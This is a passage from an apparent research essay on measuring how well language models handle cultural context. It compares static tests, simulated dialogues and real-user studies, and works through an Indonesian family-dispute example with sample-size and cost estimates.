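The length of a conversation is a poor measure of this effort, because people also write more when they are interested. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared participants' stated favourites among four assistants with their behaviour, such as which assistant they wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. Stated favourites matched behaviour only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Annotators therefore have to separate words used for repairs from words used to explore a good answer.

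Users can't judge everything they are asked about. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared pairs of models in conversations on subjects of their choice. Only 10% of the comparisons ended in a tie when people chose an overall winner, but 65% ended in a tie when they judged trust, ethics and safety. Perhaps the models were equally trustworthy, but a conversation with a median of six turns also gives people little evidence to judge by. This is a good reason to record the outcome as well as the rating.

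The same study supports recording age. The 28 models' ranks shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. The study covered only two countries, both largely English-speaking, so it can't show whether age matters more than culture in general.

Abandonment matters partly because it can feed a cycle, Oh and colleagues warn, in which badly served users leave and developers then improve their models for those who stay. But people also stay with or leave a system for reasons unrelated to its replies. In the eight non-profit projects that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues examined, institutional authority and support shaped whether a system spread beyond a pilot. A patient may keep using a poor chatbot because the clinic relies on it, so researchers need to ask people why they stayed as well as why they left.

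### A family dispute in Indonesian

In Asia Times, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The grammar and tone were fine, but ChatGPT advised him to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. The advice felt wrong to him, and Barkin attributes this to its American assumptions about individual autonomy.

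Barkin then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on several Indonesian concepts. One was *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" but which also involves awareness of one's place among other people. All three models mentioned this social side when he asked for a definition. When the word only appeared in a scenario, they treated *malu* as a private emotion to manage through self-reflection and confidence-building. The article doesn't give the number of questions or the model versions, and the models may have offered comforting advice because the scenario described someone feeling ashamed. Still, the pattern resembles the gap between knowing and applying in the Igbo and Indian studies.

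Suppose the dispute is about a woman's older brother, who borrowed money from their parents and hasn't repaid it. She wants to raise the subject without humiliating him. A static item, a simulated dialogue and a user study would each produce a different record.

| | Static item | Simulated dialogue | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "What does *malu* mean?" with four options | An Indonesian persona with this dispute and a hidden list of mistakes | Indonesians with fairly minor disputes of their own |
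| What researchers record | Right or wrong | When the model asks about the family, which listed mistakes it makes, and an AI judge's scores | The person's wording, language switches, corrections, effort and rating, and what happened two weeks later |
| Failure it can reveal | The model doesn't know the social meaning | The model knows it but advises a confrontation in front of the parents | The advice looks suitable, but the person can't or won't follow it |
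| What it leaves out | The advice | Whether real people would write or react like this | A direct comparison of 18 models on one dispute, and the brother's side of it |

*CultureConverse* could supply the middle column fairly easily because it already has 54 Indonesian personas. The hidden list would need more care. For a woman whose brother is violent, advice to break off contact could be the best reply, but a list that always counted it as an offence against family harmony would penalise it.

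The three results are most useful together. If a model gets the definition wrong, it probably needs better information about Indonesia. If it gets the definition right but recommends a public confrontation in the simulation, more facts are unlikely to help much. If it does well on both but real users find its advice useless, the researchers should suspect their hidden list or their simulated user before they doubt the users' judgment.

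### The study that is missing

No published study seems to have scored the same models on static cultural tests, simulated conversations and conversations with real users, though two studies come close to doing parts of this.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement into conversations. Participants answered questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. The gap between people using the two models was 9 points when they went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they tried the question themselves first. People sometimes left out information that a benchmark would supply, and sometimes caught the model's mistakes.

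Across questions, the model's accuracy when tested alone correlated only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. Sampling noise explains little of this, since the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if the two accuracies were really the same. When the static test allowed only a letter as the answer, its results differed from users' results by 21 points on average, compared with 10 when the model could answer freely. The models are old and the questions weren't cultural, but the study shows that a model with a large lead on a static test can have only a small one when people use it.

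The other precedent is PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues gave each participant a simulated twin. GPT-4o played the person from a profile and held its own conversations with the same four assistants. The assistants' overall strengths, as estimated from the twins' rankings, correlated at 0.98 with those estimated from people's rankings, but with only four assistants the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to almost 1. The twins named the person's favourite assistant only 32.3% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so people's inconsistency can't explain most of the twins' failure.

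A study of predictive validity for cultural tests could combine the two designs.

1. Choose 18 models and at least three countries, and publish the analysis plan in advance.
2. Sample requests from real use in each country. For each one, write a static item about the fact or norm it depends on and build a simulated conversation around it. The simulated user and the AI judge should come from companies whose models are not in the study.
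3. Recruit people in each country who have similar requests of their own. Assign the models at random and hide their names.
4. Within each country, compare the ranking from users with the rankings from the static test and the simulation.
5. Add a test that has nothing to do with culture, such as mathematics.

The mathematics test is included because strong models tend to do well on everything. If it predicts users' satisfaction in Indonesia as well as the cultural test does, the cultural test adds nothing. In measurement theory, a test has discriminant validity if it doesn't simply duplicate a measure of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this idea to 56 AI benchmarks.

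### How many people and how many models

Suppose one group of users has a failure rate of 20% and another has 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about n independent conversations:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

Several conversations with one person aren't independent, because some people explain themselves better or are easier to please. With m conversations per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of conversations is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five conversations per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so each group needs about 525 conversations, or 105 people.

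Smaller differences take many more conversations to detect. In the customer-service experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, success rates for Indian and Kenyan participants differed by 2.7 percentage points. Detecting a gap that size would take about 5,300 independent conversations per country.

An evaluation needs fewer conversations if each person talks to five different models, once each. The 290 conversations with any one model then come from 290 different people, so the factor of 1.8 doesn't apply to that model's failure rate. For 18 models, this takes 5,220 conversations and 1,044 people per country, instead of 9,450 conversations and 1,890 people if each person had all five conversations with one model. A minority that made up 10% of the sample would contribute about 104 people, which is enough to detect a ten-point gap between the minority and everyone else when averaged over all the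 models, but far too few to detect a gap that size for any single model.

The small number of models is harder to fix. If the static scores of 18 models had a correlation of 0.5 with users' results, the 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.78. Assuming, as is usual, that scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that the model with the higher static score also gives users better results about two-thirds of the time. At the ends of the interval, that share would be 51% and 78%, so the test could be anywhere from little better than a coin toss to quite useful.

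Recruiting more people would barely narrow this interval. Testing fifty independent models would narrow it to between 0.26 and 0.68, but many of the fifty would be closely related models from the same companies, so the interval would be wider than that. It would also be hard to show that simulation predicts users' results better than static tests do. Even if simulation correlated with users' results at 0.8 and static tests at 0.5, and the two kinds of test correlated with each other at 0.6, the difference would just miss significance with 18 models (p ≈ 0.053).

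Researchers could get firmer results by comparing requests as well as models, as Chang and colleagues did. A few hundred requests would show fairly precisely which kinds of failure the static items miss. Developers would then know where their tests are misleading, though not which model to choose.

### Cost, privacy and changing products

Paying participants need not cost much. At ten minutes each, 5,220 conversations take 870 hours, which would cost £10,440 per country at the PRISM-X rate of £12 an hour. Each person would spend about 50 minutes on the task. If local annotators spent another ten minutes on each transcript at the same rate, the cost would double. Recruitment fees, translation and follow-up interviews would be extra, and farmers who use a chatbot by voice would cost more to reach than people who already take surveys online.

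Researchers would have to measure return rates in a separate stage, because people come back to a paid task for the money. They could give each participant four weeks of free access to one model. With 58 people per model, a return rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, which is too large to rank the models. Pooling the data from all 1,044 people would still show whether those who had to correct a model more often were less likely to return.

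Privacy limits what researchers can keep. The woman with the family dispute can consent to sharing her conversation, but her brother hasn't agreed to it. Removing names may not hide her identity if the record also includes her religion, age and small home town. Researchers could let people check and delete their transcripts, and publish only labels and counts for sensitive subjects. Other teams couldn't then check the labels, so full conversations from a few volunteers would help.

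Comparability and realism also conflict. Petrova and colleagues sent every message to both models at once, which kept the user's side of the two conversations identical. But if only one model assumes that the user is American, the user's correction goes to both. In PRISM-X, people sent one opening message to all four assistants and then wrote to each separately. This design is better for studying repairs, since the first replies are directly comparable and the later ones show how each model handles its own mistakes.

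Companies can also change a product during the study. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by sending each question to all the models within seconds, which isn't possible in a study that lasts weeks. Researchers could spread every model's conversations evenly over the period and put a small fixed set of questions to each product every day. A sudden jump in the scores would be a reason to analyse the data before and after it separately.

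Testing a frozen version through the API would avoid the problem, but the product may behave differently for users. Wang and colleagues ranked seven systems on nine benchmarks, both through the API and through the chat products, and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the two sets of rankings. The correlation was 0.11 on a test where all the scores were between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on one where they ranged from 12% to 63%. Evaluators should therefore run the static tests through the same product that participants use, and nobody should give much weight to the order of models with nearly equal scores.

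### Which method for which question

Static tests are still the best way to check knowledge, since a wrong answer about Indonesian inheritance law or the meaning of *malu* points to something specific that a developer can fix. Their reliability has to be established before their validity. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), switching between standard, friendly and combative system prompts can move a model's position on a map of cultural values by about as much as the cultural differences being studied. The paper recommends publishing the spread of results for each question and dropping questions that are too noisy.

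Survey questions are a poor substitute for observing the advice a model gives, even when its survey answers are stable. Yao and colleagues found that asking commercial models to play a member of a culture brought them closer to that culture's scores on Hofstede's dimensions, but didn't consistently improve their answers to open-ended questions.

Simulated conversations are useful for finding faults before release, but success with a simulator shows only that an assistant can handle that simulator, as Zhou and colleagues write. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (2026) recommends adding structured human assessment to automated checks, because AI judges can't reliably infer what users were trying to achieve.

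Conversations with real users are too slow and expensive to run for every release, but Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once an experiment with people has linked a model's behaviour to an effect on users, a static test for that behaviour can replace the experiment. Suppose the Indonesian study found that people rarely used advice from a model that recommended breaking off contact before asking anything about the family. Developers could then count how often a new model does this in its first reply to a few hundred family disputes. The link would hold only for people like those in the study, so developers would need to check it again before using the same count for Brazil.
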